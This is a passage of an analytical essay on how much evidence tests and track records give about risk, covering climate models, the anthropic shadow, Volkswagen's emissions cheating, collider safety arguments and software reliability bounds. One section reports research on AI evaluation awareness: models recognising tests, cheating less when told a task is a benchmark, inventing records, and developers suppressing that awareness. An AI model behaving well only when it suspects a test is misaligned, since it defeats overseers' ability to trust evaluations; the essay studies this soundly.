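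Even a model that matches the past may fail later, because small errors can grow or conditions can change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that re-examined groundwater models after some years. None had predicted the future accurately. Oreskes and colleagues write that in such cases the modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in what was acting on it.

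They conclude that observations can never verify a model but can confirm it, and that more numerous and varied successful predictions confirm it more strongly. They want scientists to describe a model's fit to the data as good, fair or poor, because a word like "validated" discourages further questions.

The argument against verification is sound, but like Hume's argument, it applies equally to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues accept. It is therefore no reason to trust a climate model less than an eclipse forecast. Calibration, missing inputs and the poor record of groundwater models are better reasons for caution, because they affect some models much more than others. They also allow for more confidence in a model that correctly predicts things its makers could not have adjusted it to match.

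### Seventeen climate projections

Old climate projections allow that kind of test, because modellers could not calibrate them with temperatures that hadn't been measured yet. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. The number rose to 14 after adjusting for differences between the atmospheric changes the modellers had assumed and those that occurred.

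Each projection combined a prediction of how much greenhouse gas and other pollution people would release, which depends on economies, inventions and treaties, with a prediction of how the Earth would respond. Scientists can put different emissions on one scale by calculating their *radiative forcing*, the change they make to the balance between the energy the Earth receives and loses, in watts per square metre. Hausfather's team compared the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with that in the observations, without running the old models again.

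Two invented projections illustrate why this matters:

| | Projection A | Projection B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in forcing (watts per square metre) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Warming | 0.9 °C | 0.6 °C | 0.6 °C |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 0.6 °C | 0.4 °C | 0.6 °C |

Projection A had the physics right and overestimated the warming by half only because it used too high an estimate of pollution. Projection B matched the warming exactly, but only because its overestimate of pollution offset its underestimate of the Earth's response, the kind of cancellation of errors that Oreskes and colleagues warned about. A comparison of temperatures alone would favour B, even though B would be the worse guide to any future in which emissions took a different course.

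A real example resembling A is the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It projected too much warming, largely because it assumed larger increases in methane and certain industrial gases than occurred. Governments later agreed to phase out many of those industrial gases to protect the ozone layer, a decision no one could have predicted from the laws of physics.

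In Popper's terms, a climate model supports a conditional prediction of how much warming a given rise in forcing would cause. Forecasting the warming in a particular year also requires predicting emissions. Governments need the conditional prediction to decide how much pollution to allow. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs the complete forecast, so an error in the predicted emissions matters as much as an error in the physics.

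A forecaster could use this kind of correction to excuse a failed prediction by blaming the inputs. Hausfather's team reduced this risk by applying the same correction to all 17 projections, including those that already matched, and by using estimates of actual forcing that did not come from the old projections. But those estimates are uncertain, and greater uncertainty makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

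The modellers used much of the same physics and tested it on one planet over overlapping periods, so their successes, like the students' failures, were not independent. Their 14 out of 17 is therefore not a success rate in the way that 14 safe landings out of 17 would be. The result is good evidence about how average temperature responds to moderate increases in forcing, but weaker evidence about rainfall in one region or about sudden changes that might begin only at temperatures nobody has recorded.

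### What laws add to a count of whole systems

Before Webb, nobody had unfolded a telescope in space. A forecaster who counted only such telescopes would have had no cases, so the rule of succession would have given a 1 in 2 chance of success. The engineers had far more evidence from tests of the parts.

People can also use laws to work out how a result depends on conditions. A count of past flights gives one success rate for the mix of conditions those flights met. Using the physics of the fuse wire, engineers can calculate how the release device's chance of working changes if the current falls or the wire is thicker, including for combinations they have never tried. Similarly, scientists can estimate the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the modern atmosphere from the way the gas absorbs radiation, even though no list of past temperatures contains that effect.

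Testing parts also lets engineers observe failures safely. The release device failed on the ground in 2019, and its supplier could redesign it. If a system's first failure would leave no chance to try again, people may be able to learn in time only from failures of its parts and models.

One advantage of counting whole systems is that a record of missions includes the effects of causes nobody thought of. Mars Observer counts as a lost spacecraft whether or not anyone finds out why it was lost. The engineers' calculation omits any leak they overlooked, and it may also contain an ordinary mistake.

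Forecasters can therefore use a record of whole systems to correct a calculation. Suppose engineers calculated an average success rate of 95% for 50 earlier spacecraft, but only 40 succeeded. If the same method gives 95% for a new spacecraft, forecasters should expect something closer to 80%, unless they can explain why the causes of the earlier failures no longer apply. To make this correction, they need earlier systems with the same kind of calculation, so they still have to choose a reference class.

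## Good records that would have appeared anyway

A record of earlier spacecraft can correct an engineer's calculation because badly built spacecraft tend to get lost, which makes the record worse. Other records would look good even if the system were bad, either because a failure would leave nobody to see it or because the system behaves better under test than in use.

### What a hundred passed tests are worth

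A record supports the claim that a system is safe only so far as an unsafe system would probably have produced a different record. The likelihood ratio measures this:

odds after the record = odds before × P(record | safe) / P(record | unsafe).

Suppose an assessor puts the odds that a system is safe at 4 to 1, and the system then passes 100 tests. A safe system would pass them all. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of failing each test, its chance of passing all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The record is about 169 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, so the odds rise to about 675 to 1.

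Now suppose an unsafe system would recognise tests and fail only 0.1% of them. It would pass all 100 about 90% of the time, so a perfect record raises the odds that the system is safe to only about 4.4 to 1. The assessor's confidence rises from 80% to 82%, instead of to 99.9%. Reaching 675 to 1 would take more than 5,000 passed tests.

The 100 passes look the same in both cases, so the assessor can't tell from them which calculation applies. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that an unsafe system would recognise tests, the odds rise to about 42 to 1. The passes almost rule out an unsafe system that fails 5% of the time, but they hardly count against one that recognises tests. If a system of the second kind never failed a test, no number of passes could raise the odds above 40 to 1. Winter driving was similarly limited as evidence about summer.

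### Catastrophes that leave no observers

No geologist will ever discover that a supervolcano wiped out humanity 50,000 years ago. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who estimate such risks from the historical record will therefore underestimate them. ("Anthropic" here refers to human observers and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

Their simplest model covers one period of time, with a chance P of a huge eruption and a chance Q that humans survive it. Given that humans exist at the end, the chance that an eruption happened is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). The true chance P is larger than this by a factor of

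(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which the chance of an eruption, P, is 0.5 and the chance that people survive one, Q, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, which people survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. The true chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high, and this factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

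Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias does not exist. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to find in their past if they know that P is 1/2. Forecasters instead know what happened and want to estimate P.

Suppose Q is still 0.1 and survivors find two eruptions in the past 22 periods, a rate of 1 in 11. Given that they survived, two eruptions are about 15 times as probable if P is 1/2 as if it is 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues use this effect in their argument. But surviving all 22 periods is nearly 79,000 times as probable if P is 1/11. Together, the survival and the two eruptions favour 1/11 by more than 5,000 to 1, so the observed rate is a good guide to P.

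Thomas compares the survivors to a man who tosses a coin while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it never barks. Its silence suggests that there were few heads. Once the man has counted the heads, though, the silence adds nothing to what he knows about the coin. In the same way, the chance of k eruptions in N periods, with humans surviving all of them, is

(number of possible orders) × Pᵏ(1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

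The last factor, which represents survival, is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't change their relative likelihoods. Ćirković and colleagues use an equivalent expression when they extend their own model to a series of periods. With a uniform prior, this expression gives an estimate of (k + 1)/(N + 2) for P, which is Laplace's rule of succession with no correction for survival.

Some philosophers may still object that our own existence is a special kind of evidence. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She could have watched humanity die out, but she has the same geological record as humans do, and he sees no reason for her estimate to differ from theirs. He expects disagreement about the premise that people should match their confidence in an event to its known chance even when the event affects how many people exist. He defends it partly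 on the grounds that rejecting it would make ordinary reasoning about coin tosses depend on how each toss might affect future population.

Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this record in 2019 to set limits on the risk. They took a middle position on bias, modelling it and concluding that it was unlikely to change their limits much. Thomas thinks that even this correction was unnecessary, because their model of the bias left out part of the evidence. In any case, the record covers only natural dangers that our ancestors faced, so it is little help in estimating the risk from nuclear war.

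Thomas's arithmetic seems right, but survival can still mislead people who choose their cases after the outcome is known. Suppose 1,000 parachutists each attempt 500 jumps with a design that kills its user once in 500 jumps on average. About 370 will survive. A researcher who interviews only the survivors will hear of no fatal failures, and would hear of none even if the design were much worse. Following all 1,000 from their first jump would reveal about 630 deaths. A single jumper who has survived 500 jumps does have some evidence about her parachute, but it favours a perfect design over this one by only 2.7 to 1.

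Survival is even weaker evidence when the danger is growing. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI blogger thezvi writes that the lack of a big AI disaster so far "only modestly mitigates the underlying rise" in risk.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University attached portable measuring equipment to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both models had passed the official laboratory tests.

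In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official test from signs such as the car's steering position and speed. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

These cars passed the laboratory test, as clean cars would have, so a pass was almost no evidence that a car was clean. Repeating the official procedure in other laboratories would have given the same result. The road tests were informative because the software did not treat them as tests, so dirty cars produced different readings from clean ones.

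Ariane 5's guidance software did not behave differently when it was being tested, so a test at the new rocket's speeds would have exposed its fault. Volkswagen's software could have passed under almost any conditions it identified as an official test.

Volkswagen's engineers built this behaviour in deliberately. An AI model could acquire something similar without anyone planning it, because developers shape a model's behaviour through training instead of writing each rule.

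### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that somebody is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from an evaluation, and used the share of answers that pointed to a test as a score.

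They then calculated how often a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three commercial developers, the newest model did better than the older ones.

These figures depend on the details of the method. A set of questions that works well for one model can work badly for another. The models also rated real transcripts written by Claude models as more natural than those written by other companies' models, so a test's makers could change the ranking by choosing different transcripts. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

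Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In September 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During one experimental training run, the rate of test awareness in the model's reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This method gives a lower limit on test awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

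The third source of evidence is the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical test on this activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

Anthropic uses internal signals in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. An investigator examines the signals behind each transcript from an automated safety test, and a judge model scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 32% of transcripts scored this high for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that the newest card barely indicates whether awareness made the model's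 behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

Other developers' models show the same tendency. OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, describes similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the measures don't always agree. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, while data from an automated testing tool suggested the opposite.

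### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

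In other experiments, awareness of being tested made models look safer. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, which fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But they also found evidence that this awareness reduces such behaviour, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a more direct comparison on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence, which said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task.

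At those rates, if attempts are independent, a clean record of ten attempts would favour a completely honest model over Fable 5.2 by about 64 to 1 without the extra sentence, but by only about 2 to 1 with it.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look *less* safe. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar cases of real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 23% of the real ones.

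Part of the gap seems to come from what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The test matched the real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though its absolute rates were wrong.

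An assessor therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by lowering every good score by a fixed amount. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Realistic tests and records from real use

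Developers can try to make tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them while another model simulates responses from any software tools.

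If a model can't recognise such a test, it should fail about as often as in similar real situations. In the opening example, the unsafe system's failure rate would rise from 0.1% back to 5%, and 100 passes would again be strong evidence. But developers have to establish that the model did not recognise the test, and their measures of awareness are imperfect. OpenAI also warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, for instance because the simulated tools give inconsistent responses. Developers also have to simulate the most important situations, because they can't safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

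OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors that keep changing a task to look for misbehaviour. They have caught models inventing replacement records without telling the user. A search that finds no misbehaviour is better evidence of safety than a pass on a fixed test, because an unsafe model is less likely to get through the search. How much better depends on how good the auditors are at finding faults.

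Records from real use, like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, do not have to imitate real conditions, but they have other gaps. OpenAI notes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its own researchers' work may not resemble other people's. If monitors catch only one in ten failures, developers need ten times as many clean cases to support the same claim. If monitors never catch a certain kind of failure, it will not appear in the record however often it happens.

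Evaluation awareness also occurs in real use, since Hsu and Arnesen's models sometimes thought they were being tested when they were doing real work. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may stop doing so once it gets better at telling tests from real work. A model might also behave badly only when the stakes are unusually high, so millions of ordinary tasks would provide little evidence about how it behaves in those cases.

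### Evidence from a model's internals

Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In 2025, Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently during tests. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

Anthropic tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing the signals of evaluation awareness made the model modestly more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, with limited effects on other tests, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. One explanation is that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Another is that considering whether a request is a test is part of how the model detects misuse, including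 with real users. In that case, suppressing the signals damaged a working safeguard, and the result doesn't show how the model behaves in real use.

The method restores some of the difference between safe and unsafe systems' test results, because a model that behaves well only under test should behave worse when it no longer recognises one. But suppression may be incomplete. In Opus 4.6, it reduced what the model wrote about tests more than its unspoken awareness of them. Only people with access to a model's internals, usually its developer, can use the method. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside organisations make a first set of assessments. Of these, Goodfire will analyse models' internals, and Apollo Research will look for, among other things, attempts by models to work against developers during internal use.

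Suppose an examination of internals would expose 80% of the unsafe systems that pass ordinary tests, and would never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then multiply the odds of safety by five, from 4.4:1 to about 22:1. To justify the 80% figure, researchers would need to test the method on models they know to be unsafe. At present they mostly have to make such models on purpose, as Hua and colleagues did. A method that exposes those models may not expose one that became unsafe another way.

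## The chance that the argument behind a prediction is wrong

Suppose experts study a possible catastrophe and calculate that its chance is one in a billion. That is the chance if their argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full chance as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

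where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The experts' calculation gives only P(X | A).

In the paper's example, the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 1 in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

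P(X | not A) is the probability we would give the disaster if we had to discard the argument. It can be very small. One objection to the formula is that it would mean we shouldn't drop a pencil, since nobody can prove beyond doubt that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects a falling pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous.

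If experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, a mistake in their argument could mean that the true risk is lower, but by no more than one in a billion. The true risk could be higher by much more, so allowing for mistakes tends to raise the estimate. This correction barely matters for a moderate risk, which it might change from 10% to 10.001%.

Some tiny probabilities are still believable. Lottery organisers can rely on odds longer than one in a million because a lottery has a simple mechanism and they can check their calculation against many draws. Nobody can check a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe that way.

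### Theories, models and calculations

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail: its background theory (T), the model that applies the theory to the case (M), and the calculation (C). If calculation mistakes are independent of the rest,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. One piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on an incomplete theory, which left out the heat from radioactive decay because nobody had discovered it yet.

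The paper's example of a faulty model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. It exploded with the force of 15 megatons (million tons) of TNT. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as roughly 5 to 6, so the explosion was about two to four times as large as expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

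Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers expected to be practically inert. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a very effective fusion fuel. Ord and colleagues write that the neglected lithium contributed the bulk of the energy. That seems true only indirectly, because according to the website, 10 of the 15 megatons came from fission in the *tamper*, the heavy layer around the fuel. The extra fusion released more neutrons, which caused more fission.

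The reaction was already partly known. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes a paper, published on the day of the test, that estimated how readily fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7. The estimate was about seven times too low, though it covered only one of the ways this can happen. By July, Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had made its own estimate, mostly from measurements that already existed. So at least some of the evidence that could have corrected the model was available before the test.

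Castle Bravo shows that skilled physicists can leave something important out of a model even when they know the stakes are high. But it isn't evidence of how often they do so, because people remember the test for having gone wrong.

### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues' main case is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where physicists smash protons together at close to the speed of light. Before it started, some people feared that such machines might destroy the Earth. A collision might create a black hole that consumed the planet, or a lump of *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. A collision might also shift the vacuum of space into a lower-energy state in which life was impossible.

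The standard reply is the *cosmic-ray argument*. Particles from space constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. These collisions have, in effect, repeated the experiment for billions of years. If they were dangerous, the Moon and the stars should not still be there.

This is induction from an enormous record, and it relies on the natural collisions resembling the artificial ones in every way that matters. But a cosmic ray usually hits something almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving fast and may pass through the Earth or Moon without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay on Earth.

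In 1999 Dar and colleagues tried to close this gap for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter from these collisions, and newly forming stars would eventually absorb it. If it were dangerous, those stars would explode, so the observed number of exploding stars puts an upper limit on the risk. The team estimated that the risk was below one in 500 million per year of operation.

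Their argument has about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say this would easily overshadow the risk estimate, but an error in the argument doesn't mean a disaster will happen. To keep the added risk below one in 500 million, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be less than about one in 1.5 million. It may well be that low, but we can't use the argument to show this, because we would be estimating the chance of disaster if the argument fails.

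The cosmic-ray argument may have a second gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Experts can disagree even about whether an argument contains an error. Ord and colleagues count the original omission as a demonstrated flaw in a safety argument that the New York collider had relied on for five years. But if Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, the original argument had no such flaw, and the correction was a mistake.

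For black holes, physicists had mostly assumed that any tiny ones would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. In 2001, however, two physicists proposed using colliders to *test* that theory, and critics asked how anyone could rely on it for safety before the test. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with an argument in three layers:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate quickly.
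2. If they don't, black holes from cosmic rays could be harmless while those from colliders were dangerous only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge. But a black hole that can't evaporate probably can't lose its charge quickly either.
3. If black holes are stable and uncharged after all, there are two possibilities. They may grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. If they grow fast, black holes made by cosmic rays would have eaten white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense, long before the ages at which astronomers observe them.

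Each layer of the argument matters only if the ones before it fail. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the mistakes were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. But the same two physicists assembled all three, so some mistakes may be common to several layers. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that makes all three wrong, the chance that the combined argument fails is at least 1 in 100,000.

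Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That can't be the whole risk, though it may be a fair result of the calculation, because it leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong. Even if that chance were only one in a billion, the chance of disaster given a mistake would have to be below 10⁻³¹ for the total risk to be below 10⁻⁴⁰.

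Ord and colleagues estimated what level of risk would be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not settle the question.

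Their demand for more analysis was reasonable, but these figures may exaggerate the danger. If "flawed" means that any one layer contains a serious error, the other layers probably still hold, so the chance of disaster given a flaw could be far below 0.15%. If it means that all the layers fail together, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw may be too high. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because a safe run would have been 99.85% likely even with a flawed argument and a 0.15% chance of disaster.

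### The same discount for newly approved machines

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply similar reasoning to machines such as new aircraft. Let y be the highest failure probability per demand that developers claim, x the chance that the claim is wrong, and w the highest failure probability that is credible if it is wrong. Then the chance of an accident on the next demand is at most

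(1 − x) × y + x × w.

Suppose a regulator is 99% confident in a claim that a system's chance of failure is one in a billion, and sure that the chance is no higher than one in 1,000 even if the claim is wrong. The upper bound on the chance of failure is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. The table shows how improving each input changes the bound.

| Claimed limit | Confidence in the claim | Limit if the claim is wrong | Bound on the risk |
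|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Making a claim a thousand times stronger barely lowers the bound. Making errors in the argument ten times rarer, or their consequences ten times smaller, would lower it by a factor of ten. A more ambitious claim may even be harder to trust. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that AI developers may have less confidence in an argument that a system poses no risk than in one that sets a limit on the risk.

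British nuclear engineers faced this problem with the software that was to shut down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) explains that the plan required the software to fail no more than 1 in 10,000 times it was needed. The experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to show this. At one stage they seem to have reasoned that since they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 as certain.

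By the formula, if the software might fail every time when the claim is wrong, the chance that the claim is wrong must be less than 1 in 1,000. The experts would therefore have needed to be 99.91% confident in the figure of 1 in 10,000 to take that step. The weaker figure was sufficient because there was a simpler backup system that used hardware instead of software. Extensive testing later supported the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the software.

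A second argument can similarly limit the damage if the first is wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini notes that regulators welcome evidence for modest fallback claims, such as "even if one in 10 million is wrong, we can still show one in 10,000". This evidence would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but because it is not, the fallback limits the risk early in operation.

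### How safe operation lowers the bound

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, but can set no limit on the failure rate if that claim is wrong. Before the system has run, the chance that it fails on its first demand could be as high as about 1 in 5, because if the claim is wrong, the system might fail on every demand. A single safe demand rules out a system that always fails.

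As with staged deployment, the worst case is a faulty design with an intermediate failure probability, z, which gets through n demands safely with probability (1 − z)ⁿ. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues find it by conservative Bayesian inference, with a probability of 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and a probability of x on a rate of z. After n safe demands, the chance of failure on the next one is

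[(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿy + x(1 − z)ⁿz] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

and the bound is the highest value this takes for any z. A simpler expression is always slightly higher than the exact bound:

y + x / [(1 − x) × e × n], where e ≈ 2.718.

The approximation works because z(1 − z)ⁿ is largest when z is close to 1/n, where it is about 1/(e × n). For x = 0.2, y = 1/100,000 and n = 1,000, the approximation gives 10.2 in 100,000. The exact bound is 9.4 in 100,000, which agrees with the 2024 paper's figure of about 1,000 safe demands to reach one in 10,000.

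| Safe demands so far | Bound on the chance of an accident on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 120 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 92,000 |

The bound never falls below the original claim of 1 in 100,000, however long the record. After 1,000 demands, it is 9.4 in 100,000. If the developers had claimed 1 in 10 million instead, it would be 8.5 in 100,000. Keeping the original claim but halving the doubt from 20% to 10% would lower it to 4.9 in 100,000.

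People are at risk while the system handles those 1,000 demands. In the worst case behind the table, the faulty design fails about once in 900 demands, so at the outset the chance of an accident during this period is about 14%. Staged deployment makes this risk tolerable for aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) contrasts perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification with the 62 million flights the Airbus A320 family had completed by 2014. Regulators at first need confidence only for the early months of a small fleet, which they could still ground after an accident.

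When the first failure would end everything, the most important decision comes at the top of the table, before there are any safe demands to count. People who survived the first thousand demands could truthfully say that the next one looked safer, but they would have risked everything to find out. The cosmic-ray argument, if it works, is so valuable because it supplies a long record of safe trials that nobody had to choose to run. Without such a record, people can lower the bound beforehand only by reducing the chance of an error or by limiting what an error could do.

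### Where the error rate comes from

All these calculations need a figure for how often arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues collected several candidates in 2008.

| What people checked | Share with errors |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, counting only retractions | 0.006% |
| The same papers, estimated for scrutiny as close as at top journals | 0.1% to 1% |
| Doses of medicine in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
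| Statistical results in a sample from two leading journals | 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | about 88% |

The highest of these rates is about 14,000 times the lowest, so an estimate of the error rate for a new safety argument depends heavily on which reference class we choose, and none of them fits well. Journals retract a paper for an error only if the error is serious and somebody notices it, and they retract some papers for misconduct instead. Most of the errors in the statistical results came from rounding or copying and may not have affected any conclusion. We need the rate of errors large enough to overturn a safety claim, in arguments that specialists have checked with unusual care.

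Records of how past safety claims turned out would be closer to what we need. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini mention the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments proved badly wrong, and they call for research into how often such claims fail and by how much. In slides from 2025, Strigini calls these analyses "so often wrong" but gives no measured rate. Strigini lists as a future report a study of airworthiness directives, the orders that aviation regulators issue when they find a dangerous flaw in an aircraft already in service. The figures of 99%, 90% and 80% in this work are therefore illustrations.

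Even a complete list of directives and accidents would not reliably show which claims were false. A directive proves that an aircraft had a flaw, but not that its risk exceeded the claimed limit. Many false claims would also go undetected. If developers claimed one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and the true rate were a hundred times higher, the aircraft would still have about a 90% chance of flying a million hours without one.

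Even with poor data, we may be able to use the formula to reject one in a billion as the whole risk. We need to know only that the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw is probably larger than that. But replacing it with another number requires good estimates of both chances, and for a new technology we may have neither.

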